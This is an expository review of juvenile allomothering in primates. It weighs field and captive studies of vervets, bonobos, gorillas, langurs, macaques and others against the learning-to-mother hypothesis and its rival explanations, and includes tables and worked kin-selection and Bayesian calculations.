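# Juvenile allomothering and how caregiving depends on experience

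## What juvenile allomothering is and why it might be practice for motherhood

Allomothering is the care of an infant by a member of its group other than its mother. Lions, elephants and bottlenose dolphins all take an interest in infants that are not their own, and in nearly every kind of primate studied, group members try to touch or hold other females' newborns. In several monkey species, juvenile females who have never given birth are the keenest to do so. This is surprising because the juvenile spends time and effort on an infant that is not hers, and clumsy handling can harm the infant. The explanation biologists have discussed most is the learning-to-mother hypothesis, which says that a female who has practised by carrying and holding other females' infants will do better with her own.

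Much of the evidence comes from vervets, small grey monkeys of the African savanna. Typically, a young female sits next to a mother with a newborn on her belly and grooms the mother. Then she leans over, sniffs the infant and touches it. If the mother allows it, the juvenile pulls the infant onto her own belly, walks a short way with it clinging to her, then sits and grooms it. Before long the mother takes it back, or the juvenile sets it down and the mother collects it.

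That scene is a composite of findings from several studies. The grooming comes from research on vervets reported in Science News' *Will groom for snuggles*. Almost any female who groomed the mother enough could touch or sniff the infant, but mostly those with a history of grooming the mother got to hold it, and low-ranking females had to groom for longer. The ending comes from *Costs and benefits of allomothering in wild capped langurs (Presbytis pileata)* (Stanford, 1992), a study of a leaf-eating monkey in Bangladesh. The mother fetched her infant without resistance, or the other female put it down and the mother soon picked it up. The juvenile's part is based on Struhsaker's study of wild vervets in Kenya, *Social behaviour of mother and infant vervet monkeys (Cercopithecus aethiops)* (1971), which found that a mother's contacts with immature females rise sharply once she has given birth,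 and that other vervets start to handle her infant earlier than in related species.

### Care, handling and attraction

Infant handling is the neutral term for any touching, holding, grooming or carrying of an infant by a non-mother, whether or not it amounts to care. Dunayer and Berman's review *Infant Handling Among Primates* (2018) reserves the word "care" for behaviour that directly benefits the infant or its mother, such as long or protective carrying, feeding and nursing. Grooming, nuzzling and brief holding are friendly but have no observable benefit for either. Some handling is abusive, as when non-mothers bite infants, step on them or drag them over rough ground. Older papers called infant handling "aunting", which wrongly implies that the handler is always female and related to the infant.

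Natal attraction is the strong interest that group members show in newborns. It differs from infant handling because an animal can be attracted to a newborn without ever getting hold of it. Boose, White and colleagues (2018), in *Infant handling in bonobos (Pan paniscus)*, separate the two because their consequences differ. A bonobo that looks at an infant on its mother does it no harm and learns little, but one that has the infant to itself could learn to carry it, or could take it up a tree and drop it. Researchers do not fully agree on where attraction ends and handling begins. Boose and colleagues count touching and sniffing as signs of attraction, whereas Dunayer and Berman count a touch as handling, so rates from different studies may not be comparable unless the definitions match.

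A female is nulliparous if she has never given birth, primiparous if she has given birth once, and multiparous if she has given birth more than once.

Juveniles have only a short time to practise on any one infant. Newborns attract other group members with their small bodies, clumsy gait and, in some species, brightly coloured coats, and in most of the vervet's relatives these features fade by about three months of age. Dunayer and Berman cite counts from bonnet macaques, an Indian monkey, in which group members handled one-month-old infants about 5 times an hour, three-month-olds twice an hour and six-month-olds 0.6 times an hour.

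### How much species differ

In 2000 Ross and MacLarnon compared species by the percentage of total infant holding and carrying time that animals other than the mother provide. Dunayer and Berman tabulate the results by genus, and they range from 0% to over 90%.

| Primates | Share of holding and carrying by non-mothers | Forms of handling on record |
|---|---|---|
| Owl monkeys | 91.5% | Carrying |
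| Titi monkeys | 91% | Carrying, grooming, nuzzling |
| Marmosets and tamarins | 63.2% on average (46.7 to 86.7%) | Carrying, feeding, nursing |
| Colobus monkeys | 52% | Carrying |
| Siamangs | 50% | Carrying, grooming |
| Langurs (two genera) | 33% | Carrying, holding, hugging, grooming |
| Guenons, with vervets | 19.6% | Carrying, holding, touching, grooming |
| Patas monkeys | 10.3% | Carrying, nuzzling, grooming, nursing |
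| Macaques | 3.9% on average (0 to 13%) | Touching, sniffing, grooming, limited holding |
| Chimpanzees | 3.8% | Touching, grooming, holding, carrying |
| Baboons | 1.3% | Touching, sniffing, grooming, limited holding |
| Gibbons and orangutans | 0% | None listed |

We can learn little about juveniles from the highest figures, because "non-mothers" includes fathers, and in titi and owl monkeys the father does most of the carrying. Marmosets and tamarins usually bear twins, and the anthropologist Hrdy writes in Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* that adult males carry them for most of the day and lose weight doing it. Time with allomothers also varies widely within a species. Stanford followed twelve capped langur infants through their first month and found that they spent a third of the daytime with allomothers on average, but individual infants ranged from 3.3% to 61%.

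Juveniles may be interested in infants even where the table's numbers are lowest. A young macaque may touch and sniff infants many times a day but hardly ever carry one. Dunayer and Berman point out that this kind of handling may not give her much useful practice. This matters for every test of the hypothesis, because if handling turned out to make no difference to later mothering in macaques, the reason could be either that practice doesn't help or that macaques get so little of it.

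Species probably differ so much because their mothers differ, since attraction to infants is close to universal in primates. Hrdy attributes the difference to how possessive mothers are. A wild ape mother does not let others hold her baby, however many want to. McKenna proposed in 1979 that the difference comes from diet. Leaf-eating monkeys such as langurs have less to fight over, so their females have looser hierarchies, and a low-ranking mother can get her infant back from a higher-ranking female. Ross and MacLarnon later found no significant link between diet and care by non-mothers across species. McKenna's point about rank has held up somewhat better. Chism compared the vervet's relatives in 2000 and found that mothers are generally more relaxed about handing over infants where dominance matters less, but her analysis was qualitative, and few people have quantified the relationship.

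### The learning-to-mother hypothesis

Lancaster, who watched wild vervets, proposed in 1971 that young females who take infants are practising motherhood. She also thought that a young female's chances of getting an infant depend more on the mother's permission than on whether the two are related. Hrdy, who studied langurs in India, developed the idea in 1976, building on Trivers's theory of parental investment. As Stanford summarises her argument, allomothering is a selfish act that prepares the young female to be a better mother but may harm the infant and its mother. The evidence was that in some species nulliparous and pregnant females are eager to take infants, and mothers are reluctant to give them up.

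The hypothesis depends on females having to learn how to mother. Maestripieri and Roney (2006) argue in *Evolutionary developmental psychology* that female monkeys and apes do have to learn. A first-time mouse or rat mother shows the full range of maternal behaviour as soon as her litter arrives, with no earlier experience of pups. A monkey mother has to know how to carry an infant the right way up, let it keep hold of the nipple long enough to feed, fend off other group members who want it, and later wean it. First-time monkey mothers do worse at this than experienced ones, and more of their infants die.

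It is easy to run two claims together here:

- *The effect claim:* handling infants before her first birth makes a female a better mother.
- *The function claim:* young females evolved their interest in infants because of that benefit.

The effect claim and the function claim can each be true without the other. Suppose females evolved a strong response to infants because mothers need one, and the response simply appears years before it is useful. Juveniles might still gain some skill from handling infants, even though the handling did not evolve for that purpose. The effect claim would then be true and the function claim false. Biologists use the term exaptation for a trait that has a useful effect it did not originally evolve for. The function claim could also be true and the effect claim false, since Maestripieri and Roney note that a trait shaped by past selection need not bring any benefit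 today if conditions have changed. In a well-fed captive colony where almost every firstborn lived, the infants of practised and unpractised mothers would survive at similar rates, even if practice had mattered a great deal in the wild.

So the two claims need different evidence. To test the effect claim, researchers can compare the mothering of females who did and did not handle infants when young, preferably females who are otherwise alike. The function claim needs evidence about design, namely whether interest in infants appears in the animals that need the practice, at the age when they need it, and in species whose mothers have to learn.

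Several predictions follow from the hypothesis, and they are not equally informative.

- *Who handles.* Immature and nulliparous females should handle infants more than females who have already raised some. Observers can check this in a season. It is also weak evidence, because a juvenile has no infant of her own in her arms and may just have more free time.
- *Improvement.* A young female should handle infants better after practice than before it.
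- *Firstborns.* Females who handled a lot should raise their first infants more successfully. This is the direct test of the effect claim, and as Boose and colleagues explain, it takes records long enough to follow a juvenile to her own first birth, which are scarce for such long-lived animals. Even then a correlation could mislead, since a healthy female with a strong liking for infants might both handle more and mother better.
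- *Timing.* Interest should be high in the years before first reproduction. Maestripieri and Roney go further: where conditions lead females to breed early, interest in infants should develop early as well.
- *Species.* Juvenile interest should be marked in long-lived animals that learn to mother and missing in short-lived ones that don't.
- *Resistance.* If beginners are clumsy, mothers should try to keep infants away from them, though less so when the beginner is a relative.

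Dunayer and Berman add that the hypothesis doesn't predict which infants a juvenile should prefer by kinship or rank, since any infant would do equally well for practice. A strong preference based on either therefore needs a further explanation, and several have been proposed.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative is the by-product hypothesis, in which handling has no function. On this view, selection made females highly responsive to infants because a mother who ignores her own will lose it, and they respond to other females' infants too. Hrdy describes a similar account, called "misplaced parental care", which the ornithologists Ligon and Burt gave for how helpers evolved in birds. She illustrates it with a neighbour's terrier that chased a cat away from her kittens and nursed them herself. The dog was not helping kin or seeking an ally, and practice for motherhood seems an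 unlikely explanation.

Dunayer and Berman treat the by-product hypothesis as a null hypothesis and find strong support for it in macaques and baboons. They also note that it doesn't account for males that often handle infants in some species, juveniles that handle infants more than adults do, or the special attraction of high-ranking mothers' infants. They also count against it the reluctance of macaque and baboon mothers to let others handle their infants. This objection seems weaker than the others, because a mother has reason to protect her infant from rough handling whatever the handler's motive.

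Kin selection could give the handler a second kind of benefit. A gene that disposes its bearer to help can spread if the help goes to animals likely to carry copies of it. A juvenile who minds her sister's infant may keep it alive, or free the sister to eat more and breed again sooner. Sashaw (2012), in a thesis on free-ranging vervets in South Africa, found that mothers get the extra energy they need to produce milk by feeding more than other females do. In capped langurs, Stanford found that mothers spent 43% of their time feeding when another female had the newborn and 32% when they had it themselves, while the allomothers' own feeding fell from 42% to 38%. The statistical evidence for both differences is weak. The mothers' gain was not significant (P = 0.11), and he reports the allomothers' loss as significant (P = 0.045) on a t value of 1.03, which is too small to be significant at any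 sample size.

According to the alliance formation hypothesis, the handler benefits through her relationship with the mother. Monkeys live among rivals, so a female benefits from having another who will support her in fights. If careful handling strengthens the bond between handler and mother, the handler may receive that support later. Hrdy also raised this possibility, particularly for species with steep female hierarchies, where a high-ranking ally is most valuable. Vervets complicate the hypothesis because they groom the mother before touching her infant. The handler seems to be grooming in exchange for access, and it is not obvious why she should have to offer the mother both grooming and careful handling.

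Under the reproductive competition hypothesis, a female who harms a rival's infant removes a future competitor of her own offspring. Shopland and Altmann, in *Fatal intragroup kidnapping in yellow baboons*, describe a case from Amboseli in Kenya in which a juvenile took a five-day-old infant from a healthy first-time mother. The juvenile outranked the mother, who did not retrieve the infant, and it died. Such deaths are rare in the record, though rough handling is common. It is also hard to infer a motive or function from a single death, because a clumsy learner can kill an infant too. The hypothesis looks weak as a general explanation of handling. Dunayer and Berman cite counts from Japanese macaques of 17.8 friendly acts of handling an hour against 1.0 abusive ones, even though competition should be fiercest in a species with a strict hierarchy.

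The explanations lead to different predictions about what researchers should see in the field. Most of these predictions come from Boose and colleagues, who made them before looking at their bonobos.

| Explanation | Who should handle most | Whose infants | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to mother | Immature and nulliparous females | Any | Handlers raise their firstborns better |
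| By-product | Females, with mothers handling at least as much as juveniles | Any | No benefit to anyone |
| Kin selection | Relatives of the infant | Relatives' | Infant survives better, or its mother breeds again sooner |
| Alliance formation | Females who gain from an ally | Those of useful allies | Mothers back their infants' handlers in fights |
| Reproductive competition | Adult females, often roughly | Unrelated and low-ranking mothers' | Infant suffers or dies |

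More than one row can apply at once. A juvenile who carries her baby brother may learn something, help a relative and please her mother at the same time. Only the function claim really competes with the other rows. Even if handling originated purely as a by-product, it could still make juveniles better mothers later.

### When should a mother lend her infant?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how practice and kinship interact. Suppose that handling an infant raises the chance that the handler's own first infant survives by 10 percentage points, but raises the handled infant's risk of death by 4 points. Natural selection depends on how many copies of genes are passed on, so each effect has to be weighted by relatedness, the fraction of genes that two animals share through recent descent. A mother's relatedness is 0.5 to her infant and 0.25 to her grandchild.

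If the juvenile who wants the infant is the mother's own daughter, the infant that gains from the practice will be the mother's grandchild:

0.25 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025 − 0.020 = +0.005

If the juvenile is unrelated, the mother has no genetic stake in that future infant:

0 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.020

The mother should lend her infant to her daughter and refuse the stranger. The calculation would be different for the handler and for the infant. In the table below, the daughter and the infant have different fathers, as is common in groups with several males, so their relatedness is 0.25.

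| Whose genetic interest | Handler is the mother's daughter | Handler is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | +0.005 | −0.020 |
| Handler | +0.040 | +0.050 |
| Infant | −0.0275 | −0.040 |

The juvenile gains and the infant loses in both columns. The juvenile gains more when the infant is unrelated to her, because none of the risk then falls on her kin. This pattern matches what Hrdy meant by a selfish act, and it fits the eager juveniles and reluctant mothers she had in mind.

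The mother gains only slightly by lending her infant to her daughter. The benefit must be more than twice the risk, so at a risk of 5 points she would break even. This calculation also assumes that the daughter lives to breed. If her chance of reaching a first birth is below 80%, the expected benefit drops under 0.020 and the mother should refuse her too. The same is true if the daughter needs to practice on two of the mother's infants, each at a 4-point risk, to gain her 10 points of skill. But if the extra feeding time improved the infant's own survival by more than 4 points, the mother would gain by lending to anybody. Grooming from the handler might make up part of the difference, which would give an unrelated vervet a reason to groom the mother before trying to handle her infant.

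According to the sum, a mother should lend her infant mainly to her daughters if handling is practice. But she would also do this if handling were help between relatives and taught the daughters nothing. Kin preference alone therefore can't distinguish learning to mother from kin selection in field tests.

### Kinds of experience, skill and motivation

Handling other females' infants is only one way a young female monkey experiences maternal care. Maestripieri and Roney also list being raised by her own mother, watching her mother with younger siblings and other females with their young, and eventually having infants herself. These experiences are of three kinds: being cared for, watching care and giving care. A female may start giving care before her first birth, by handling other females' infants, or only afterwards, with her own.

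In an ordinary group, a juvenile is cared for, watches others give care and gives care itself during the same period, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence. A motherless mother, a female monkey who was raised without a mother and later gives birth, has missed being cared for. If she grew up alone, she has also missed watching care and giving it, so we can't tell from her failures with her own infant which loss caused them. Maestripieri and Roney judge that experience with one's own mother, with other infants and with one's own offspring are "probably all equally important", but this is a guess about their relative importance, as the studies they cite did not compare the three.

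Maternal competence also needs to be distinguished from maternal motivation. Competence is skill at keeping an infant alive and well by holding, nursing, carrying, retrieving and protecting it. Motivation is readiness to approach an infant and tend it. A juvenile who is eager to hold a newborn but carries it upside down has the motivation without the skill. Dunayer and Berman describe the opposite case, in females who handle their own infants expertly but abuse other females' infants. Their treatment of their own infants suggests that they know how to hold one. Infant deaths, the measure most readily available from long-term records, do not separate competence from motivation, since an infant can die because its mother held it badly or because she walked away from it.

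The hypothesis, as Lancaster and Hrdy stated it, is mostly about skill. It assumes that the young female is already motivated, because her attraction to infants leads her to practise. A study that counts only surviving firstborns cannot show whether giving care also strengthens her motivation to give it.

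## Field observations of who handles infants and whether their skill improves

Most field studies of infant handling count which animals do it. Far fewer test whether a young female gets better at it, and very few follow her until she has an infant of her own. The counts test only the first prediction of the learning-to-mother hypothesis, which is that immature and nulliparous females handle infants most.

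### Species in which young females handle most

Boose and colleagues watched 19 bonobos at a zoo in Columbus, Ohio, for 1,819 hours between 2011 and 2015. They recorded 1,778 bouts of infant handling, 1,700 of them friendly, not counting play or anything that happened while the infant was clinging to its mother. That is about one bout an hour, although the paper gives the rate as 0.68. Handling was common in this group, but reports of it from wild bonobos are scarce.

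Juvenile female bonobos, aged three to eight, handled each available infant about once every 13 hours, and adolescent females, aged eight to thirteen, about once every 11 hours. Adult females, who were all mothers, handled infants significantly less often. Juvenile males handled infants almost as often as juvenile females (0.071 bouts per infant per hour against 0.077), which practice for motherhood cannot explain. The sexes differed only in adolescence, when females kept handling infants at a rate of 0.093 and males nearly stopped, at 0.008. Wild bonobos first give birth at 13 to 15, so females stayed interested in infants through the years just before they would need the skill.

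That fits the hypothesis well, but the data come from three juvenile females, two juvenile males and two adolescent males. The analysis also treats each animal's yearly rate as a separate data point, so one keen juvenile can count several times.

Wild female mountain gorillas rarely handle other females' infants. Grueter and colleagues (2019) analysed eight years of records on 13 groups. In 25,600 hours, observers saw females other than the mother handle an infant 1,240 times, or about once every 21 hours. Females related to the mother handled infants more often, as did females with no offspring. In its summary of the study, the Fossey Fund, the conservation organisation that keeps the records, describes the higher rate among females with no offspring as consistent with learning to mother. It lists whether handlers later succeed better as mothers as an open question.

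Young gorilla females are also drawn to dead infants. *Responses of mountain gorillas Gorilla beringei beringei to deceased infants* covers 141 infant deaths over 21.7 years. Mothers carried the body after 60.5% of deaths, for an average of 4.9 days. Among the other animals that carried bodies, females with no offspring or only one were over-represented. Carrying a dead infant does not benefit it, so help between relatives does not easily explain the behaviour unless the carrier cannot tell that the infant is dead. The by-product hypothesis explains it more easily, as a strong response to anything that looks like an infant. An evolved urge to practise could also lead a juvenile to pick up a body.

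Even where young females are the most eager to handle infants, they may get little practice. Earlier research on black-and-white colobus monkeys in Ghana found that nulliparous females and the mother's relatives handle infants most regularly. In *All together now*, King, Rissling and colleagues (2024) timed the handling of 25 infants in the same population and found that non-mothers provided 5.5% of it. Ross and MacLarnon give a figure of 52% for colobus monkeys, but theirs is a share of holding and carrying, whereas King and colleagues also counted nursing and followed infants until weaning, at over a year old on average.

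### Bridging in Tibetan macaques

Female Tibetan macaques often handle infants through a ritual called bridging. Two females sit facing each other and lift an infant, one by its shoulders and the other by its hips, and touch or lick it while chattering their teeth. One of the two is usually the mother, and she never lets the other take the infant away completely. A young female can therefore touch an infant under supervision but not carry it.

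In *Bridging may help young female Tibetan macaques Macaca thibetana learn to be a mother*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2018) observed 13 females at Mount Huangshan in China for 29 hours each and recorded 248 acts of bridging. In 192 of them, a female approached a mother and bridged with the mother's infant. Mothers received 1.25 acts an hour from subadult females and 0.34 from adults, which the researchers interpret as support for the idea that bridging helps young females learn to mother.

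Another result in the same paper undermines this reading. Females initiated 0.036 acts of bridging per hour before they gave birth and 1.10 per hour afterwards. If bridging were practice for a first infant, they should have done most of it before the birth. Four of the five subadults became mothers before the observations ended, so females who already had an infant probably did much of the bridging credited to females without one.

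The paper's evidence on firstborns has the same problem. Two of the five firstborns lived past three months. Their mothers bridged 1.98 times an hour, compared with 0.38 for the three mothers whose infants died. Five infants are too few to show much, and the infants' survival could easily have affected the bridging rates rather than the reverse. A mother can bridge only while her infant is alive, and one of these firstborns died at 11 days.

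Zhang and colleagues also reject the rival explanations too quickly. They found no significant preference for relatives or for high-ranking partners, but those comparisons used six to eleven animals, so a real preference could have gone undetected. They also found that two females groomed each other more after bridging than when they were close together without having bridged, as the alliance formation hypothesis predicts.

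### Species in which mothers and older females handle most

Mantled howler monkeys show the opposite pattern to bonobos. In *Infant Handling in Mantled Howler Monkeys*, Czerwinski, Rangel-Negrín and Dias (2025) followed 14 infants in four groups in southern Mexico for 743 hours and recorded 232 handling events. Adult females accounted for 59% of these events, adult males for 24% and immature animals for 16%. Lactating females accounted for three-quarters of the adult females' handling events. Most of these lactating females presumably had infants of their own to practise caring for.

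The howlers are an imperfect counterexample, though. Observers cannot tell the sex of an immature mantled howler by sight, so the study can't show whether young females handle infants more than young males do. Handling events also lasted only about a minute, and the team saw just one act of care, a female hugging an infant during rain. The infant initiated contact in 47% of events, so some animals may have high counts partly because they sit near mothers.

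Dunayer and Berman collected similar findings across primates. The table below sorts the clearer cases by who handles most, with the howlers added.

| Most frequent handlers | Species |
|---|---|
| Immature females without offspring | Vervets, blue monkeys, black-and-white colobus, rhesus macaques, Japanese macaques, bonobos |
| Older juvenile or young adult females | Wedge-capped capuchins, Bolivian squirrel monkeys |
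| Females of all ages | Bonnet macaques, moor macaques, white-faced capuchins |
| Adult females | Ring-tailed lemurs, patas monkeys, capped langurs, chacma baboons, mantled howlers |
| Studies disagree | Barbary macaques |

These rankings don't separate interest in infants from access to them. Capped langurs appear in the adult row partly because mothers keep their infants away from inexperienced juveniles, as the hypothesis predicts. The juveniles may be just as eager to handle infants as young vervets are.

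Findings from chacma baboons are harder to reconcile with the idea that females handle infants to practise mothering. In one study, females with young infants of their own were the most attracted to infants, and Dunayer and Berman cite similar results from several macaque species. Dunayer and Berman suggest that the hormones behind maternal responsiveness also partly drive handling. If so, nursing females handle other females' infants partly because they are already in a maternal state, which fits the by-product hypothesis.

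### What the handler's age can prove

Even if juvenile females were the most frequent allomothers in every species, this would be weak evidence that handling infants evolved as practice, because the rival explanations can predict the same pattern.

If handling is a way of helping relatives, juveniles should do a lot of it, because their mothers are still producing siblings they can help. The bonobo observations partly fit this prediction. Related pairs accounted for more handling than expected in three of the five years, less than expected in one, and about as much as expected in the other.

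If handling infants helps young females gain allies, those with few allies have the most to gain. Boose and colleagues found that bonobos who handled infants more also received more support in fights from mothers they weren't related to, although handling accounted for only 13% of the variation in support. Older bonobo females tend to support younger ones anyway, so the correlation could arise because young females both handle infants and attract support.

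Researchers derive different predictions from the by-product hypothesis. Dunayer and Berman expect both experienced mothers and juveniles to handle infants often. Boose and colleagues tested a version that predicts more handling by mothers than by juveniles, because pregnancy and experience prime the maternal brain. But the responsiveness a mother needs could also develop years before her first birth, and adult females might handle other females' infants less only because they are busy with their own. Juveniles would then handle infants more than adults do, even if handling had no function.

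A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a count should move us. Say that juvenile females would lead in 90% of species if handling evolved as practice, and in 60% if it were a by-product. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and then learned that juveniles lead in one species, should raise the probability of practice from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If juveniles turned out not to lead, the probability would fall to

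0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%

With these numbers, a species like the howlers counts for more than a species like the bonobos. The lower rows of the table therefore weaken the hypothesis more than the top row supports it, at least if we expect one explanation to cover all primates. Dunayer and Berman doubt that any single explanation will. The species in the top row are also not independent cases, because vervets, blue monkeys and the two macaques are close relatives that may have inherited their juveniles' interest in infants from a common ancestor.

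Comparing young females with young males is more informative than comparing them with adults. Young males also have no infants of their own to carry and have siblings to help, so neither free time nor the benefit of helping siblings can explain a sex difference. But only females will become mothers. In this comparison, juvenile bonobos provide almost no support for the learning-to-mother hypothesis, while adolescents provide considerable support. The by-product hypothesis could also explain the adolescent difference, however, if female puberty triggers the responsiveness that mothers need.

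Counts of who handles infants can't show whether handling makes a female a better mother, because they stop before the juvenile has an infant of her own. Young females could do far more of the handling than other group members and still learn nothing from it. In a species where adults do most of the handling, the few juveniles who get hold of an infant might still learn from it.

### Oxytocin in the bonobos

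Boose and colleagues also measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, milk release and maternal behaviour. Injecting it can start maternal behaviour in rats. The researchers reasoned that if young females are rehearsing motherhood when they handle infants, handling might be accompanied by the same hormonal response that mothers have to their own infants.

Keepers had trained the bonobos to urinate on request for a small food reward, and the team collected 401 urine samples from 18 animals. The baseline was 161 samples from animals that had not groomed, had sex or handled an infant in the past hour. Another 79 samples came from animals that had handled an infant in the past hour but had not groomed or had sex. Across all animals, average oxytocin was 1,178 picograms per milligram of creatinine at baseline and 1,320 after handling, a rise of 12%. (Dividing by creatinine, a waste product,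 corrects for how dilute the urine is.) Levels were higher after handling in juvenile and adolescent females and lower in every other class, with the largest drop in adult females.

Boose and colleagues call their results exploratory and did not report a significance test for the hormone comparison. They had an average of just over four post-handling samples per animal. The data do not establish that handling increases oxytocin in juveniles and adolescents, although Dunayer and Berman draw that conclusion in their review. A young female may seek out an infant when her oxytocin is already high, or something else she does around the same time may raise it. The team excluded some activities but not play, for example. Urine samples also give only a rough idea of oxytocin activity in the brain, where the hormone affects behaviour.

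Recent nursing may explain the drop in adult females. Nursing releases oxytocin, and the team's definition of a baseline did not rule it out. If mothers had often just nursed their own infants before giving a baseline sample, their baseline would be high and almost any other activity would appear to lower oxytocin.

If a larger study confirmed the pattern, it would show that handling infants is associated with a hormonal change in young females but not in young males. That would make idle curiosity about a novel object a less likely explanation for the handling. The finding would be evidence about motivation but not about skill.

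It would not settle the function claim either. Boose and colleagues expected that if handling were a by-product, it would raise oxytocin only in females who had given birth, but this follows only if pregnancy creates the response. If the response develops before puberty, handling could be a by-product and still raise oxytocin in juveniles. Oxytocin also has a role in social bonding among unrelated chimpanzees, so the rise could reflect a growing relationship with the infant or its mother. The team thinks this less likely because oxytocin did not rise in other handlers.

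### Does handling get better with practice?

The best evidence of improvement comes from vervets. Dunayer and Berman report that Meaney, Lozos and Stewart (1990) found that nulliparous females carried infants more skilfully after a single season of experience, as measured by infants clinging to the carrier more and the carrier supporting them less.

These measures fit how monkeys carry infants. An infant held the right way up against the carrier's belly can cling to her fur by itself, which lets her walk on all four limbs. If she holds it sideways, she has to keep an arm around it and hobble. More clinging and less support therefore suggest that she has learned how to position the infant. These measures reflect maternal competence more closely than a count of how often she handles infants, which could rise just because she wants to hold them more.

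The result supports the prediction that practice improves handling, but other things also change over a season. Infants grip better as they get older, so the comparison has to use infants of the same age. The young female also grows, and a larger body may be easier to cling to. Ruling out growth would require comparing her with females of the same age who had carried infants less, and Dunayer and Berman mention no such comparison in their account of the study.

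A young female has also spent the season watching mothers. *Commentary on the Adaptive Significance of Sociality Around Parturition Events* notes that juvenile and subadult females in several species, including patas monkeys and Japanese macaques, follow females in labour and watch them give birth. A young female this interested in mothers and newborns probably also sees a lot of competent carrying. Even a real improvement in her skill might therefore come partly from watching care, not only from giving it.

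Carrying is also only one part of mothering. A nulliparous female can't practise nursing, and if the mother takes the infant back after a few minutes, the female gets little experience of protecting it or of continuing to look after it when she would rather eat.

In Hanuman langurs, by contrast, handling seemed to get worse with age and experience, according to Dunayer and Berman's summary of Scollay and DeBold (1980). Older juveniles and adult females treated infants more aggressively than younger juveniles did and carried them less skilfully. The study also found that juvenile females did most of the handling, as the learning-to-mother hypothesis predicts.

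This appears to contradict the idea that handling trains females to care for infants, but the cause could be a change in motivation. An adult langur may know how to hold an infant but take little trouble over one that isn't hers, especially if it will grow up to compete with her own offspring. Her rough handling would then be poor evidence of how she treats her own infant. Motivation is a weaker explanation for the less adept carrying, although carelessness can look much like a lack of skill.

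Watching the same females with their own infants would help to separate the two. If they are clumsy with those as well, they have not learned much from years of handling other females' infants.

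## Follow-up studies of handlers when they have their own first infants

Few researchers have compared firstborn survival in females who often handled infants when young and females who didn't, and their results conflict. Among vervets, marmosets and tamarins, females with more practice lost fewer firstborns, but practice made no difference in two macaque species.

### Why firstborns die more often

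Practice can only help if first-time mothers have room to improve, and in most primates they do. In 15 of the 21 primate studies that Pusey reviewed in 2012, younger or first-time mothers were less successful at raising infants. Arlet, Isbell and colleagues cite her count in *Maternal Investment and Infant Survival in Gray-Cheeked Mangabeys (Lophocebus albigena)* (2014) and add nine years of records on this forest monkey in Uganda. Of the 76 infants born in their four groups, 30 died or disappeared.

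In their model, a firstborn mangabey's risk of death was about twice that of a later-born infant. The estimate is rough because only 12 of the 76 infants were firstborns. Its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below equal risk to about four times the risk. The paper's P value of 0.035 matches a one-sided test on the published estimate and standard error, but a two-sided test would give 0.07.

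Five of the 12 firstborns fell from trees and died while adult males were fighting, compared with two of the 64 later infants. Arlet and colleagues stress that young mothers are still growing and have less energy to spare for an infant, but a shortage of energy doesn't obviously explain falls. A first-time mother may hold her infant less securely or be slower to get out of the males' way. Practice might improve both, though she may also just be smaller and weaker.

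Most of the other known causes of firstborn deaths have little to do with the mother's skill. First-time mothers have smaller infants in yellow baboons and mandrills, and a rhesus macaque's milk contains more energy as she gets older and has more pregnancies. In many primates, sons take more of a mother's resources to raise than daughters, and first-born rhesus sons die more often than first-born daughters. Eight of the 11 mangabey firstborns of known sex were male, and male mangabeys survived less well than females in general (43% against 60%). Young red deer and red squirrel mothers, which the learning-to-mother hypothesis was not meant to cover, also lose more offspring than older mothers.

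Adult males may also be a danger to firstborn infants. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* notes that males in many primate species prefer to mate with females who have already had offspring. In species where females mate with several males, each of those males might be the father, which makes him less likely to kill the infant. A young female who attracts fewer mates gets less of this protection. The paper proposes that her firstborn is therefore at greater risk, and practice at carrying infants would not reduce that risk.

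The *Commentary on the Adaptive Significance of Sociality Around Parturition Events* notes that in many species, first-time mothers and their newborns die more often around the birth and more often fail to bond with each other. Researchers often attribute this to inexperience, but also to the larger hormonal and physical changes of a first birth. A mother who never bonds with her newborn may lack the motivation to care for it, even if she has the skill.

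Most first-time mothers seem motivated to care for their infants. *Multiparous and primiparous mothers partially differ in how they allocate maternal behaviour* (Amici, Pinnecke and colleagues, 2025) lists several monkey species in which first-time mothers stay closer to their infants than experienced mothers do, or approach them more often. First-time mothers also wean later in several species, perhaps to make up for poorer milk. This extra effort may sometimes be enough to offset inexperience. Stanton and colleagues found in 2014 that first-time chimpanzee mothers at Gombe in Tanzania nursed and groomed their infants more than experienced mothers did, and that their infants survived about as well.

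Amici and colleagues observed seven captive gorilla mothers, four of them first-time mothers. The experienced mothers seemed to have more contact with their infants in the early months and less later on, though the evidence was borderline (P = 0.053). They also cite earlier research on wild mountain gorillas that found no significant difference in mortality between firstborns and later infants. This finding weakens the idea that primates need to practise on other females' infants, because mountain gorilla females rarely handle them. These females may learn enough by watching, or gorilla infants may be easier to keep alive.

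Comparing first-time mothers with each other is a much better test of practice than comparing them with experienced mothers, because they are all young and giving birth for the first time. First births differ from later ones in too many ways for the second comparison to isolate the effect of practice. Other causes of firstborn deaths still limit how much practice could help. Suppose that 60% of firstborns and 80% of later infants survive, and that half of the difference comes from the mothers' small bodies and poor milk. Even perfect practice would save only ten more firstborns in every hundred.

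### Vervets, marmosets and tamarins

The best-known positive result comes from a captive population of vervets. Fairbanks reported in 1990 that females who had spent more time carrying infants when they were immature were more likely to have surviving offspring. Arlet and colleagues describe this as a benefit to first-time mothers. Dunayer and Berman consider vervets the strongest support for the learning-to-mother hypothesis because vervets also become more skilled at carrying over a season. Fairbanks's measure also suited the question well, because time spent carrying is closer to real practice than a count of touches.

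The size of the benefit is harder to establish. The volunteer-written Psychology Wiki quotes a summary of Fairbanks's research in which first-time mothers with a lot of experience raised all their firstborns to maturity, while those with little experience raised fewer than half. These figures need caution because they are second-hand and because 100% survival would be extraordinary for any group of first-time primate mothers. If that figure is right, it probably describes a small number of lucky or well-kept animals. *Lonely, stressed-out moms*, a review of mood disorders around childbirth, nonetheless uses the finding to support the idea that girls benefit from looking after babies.

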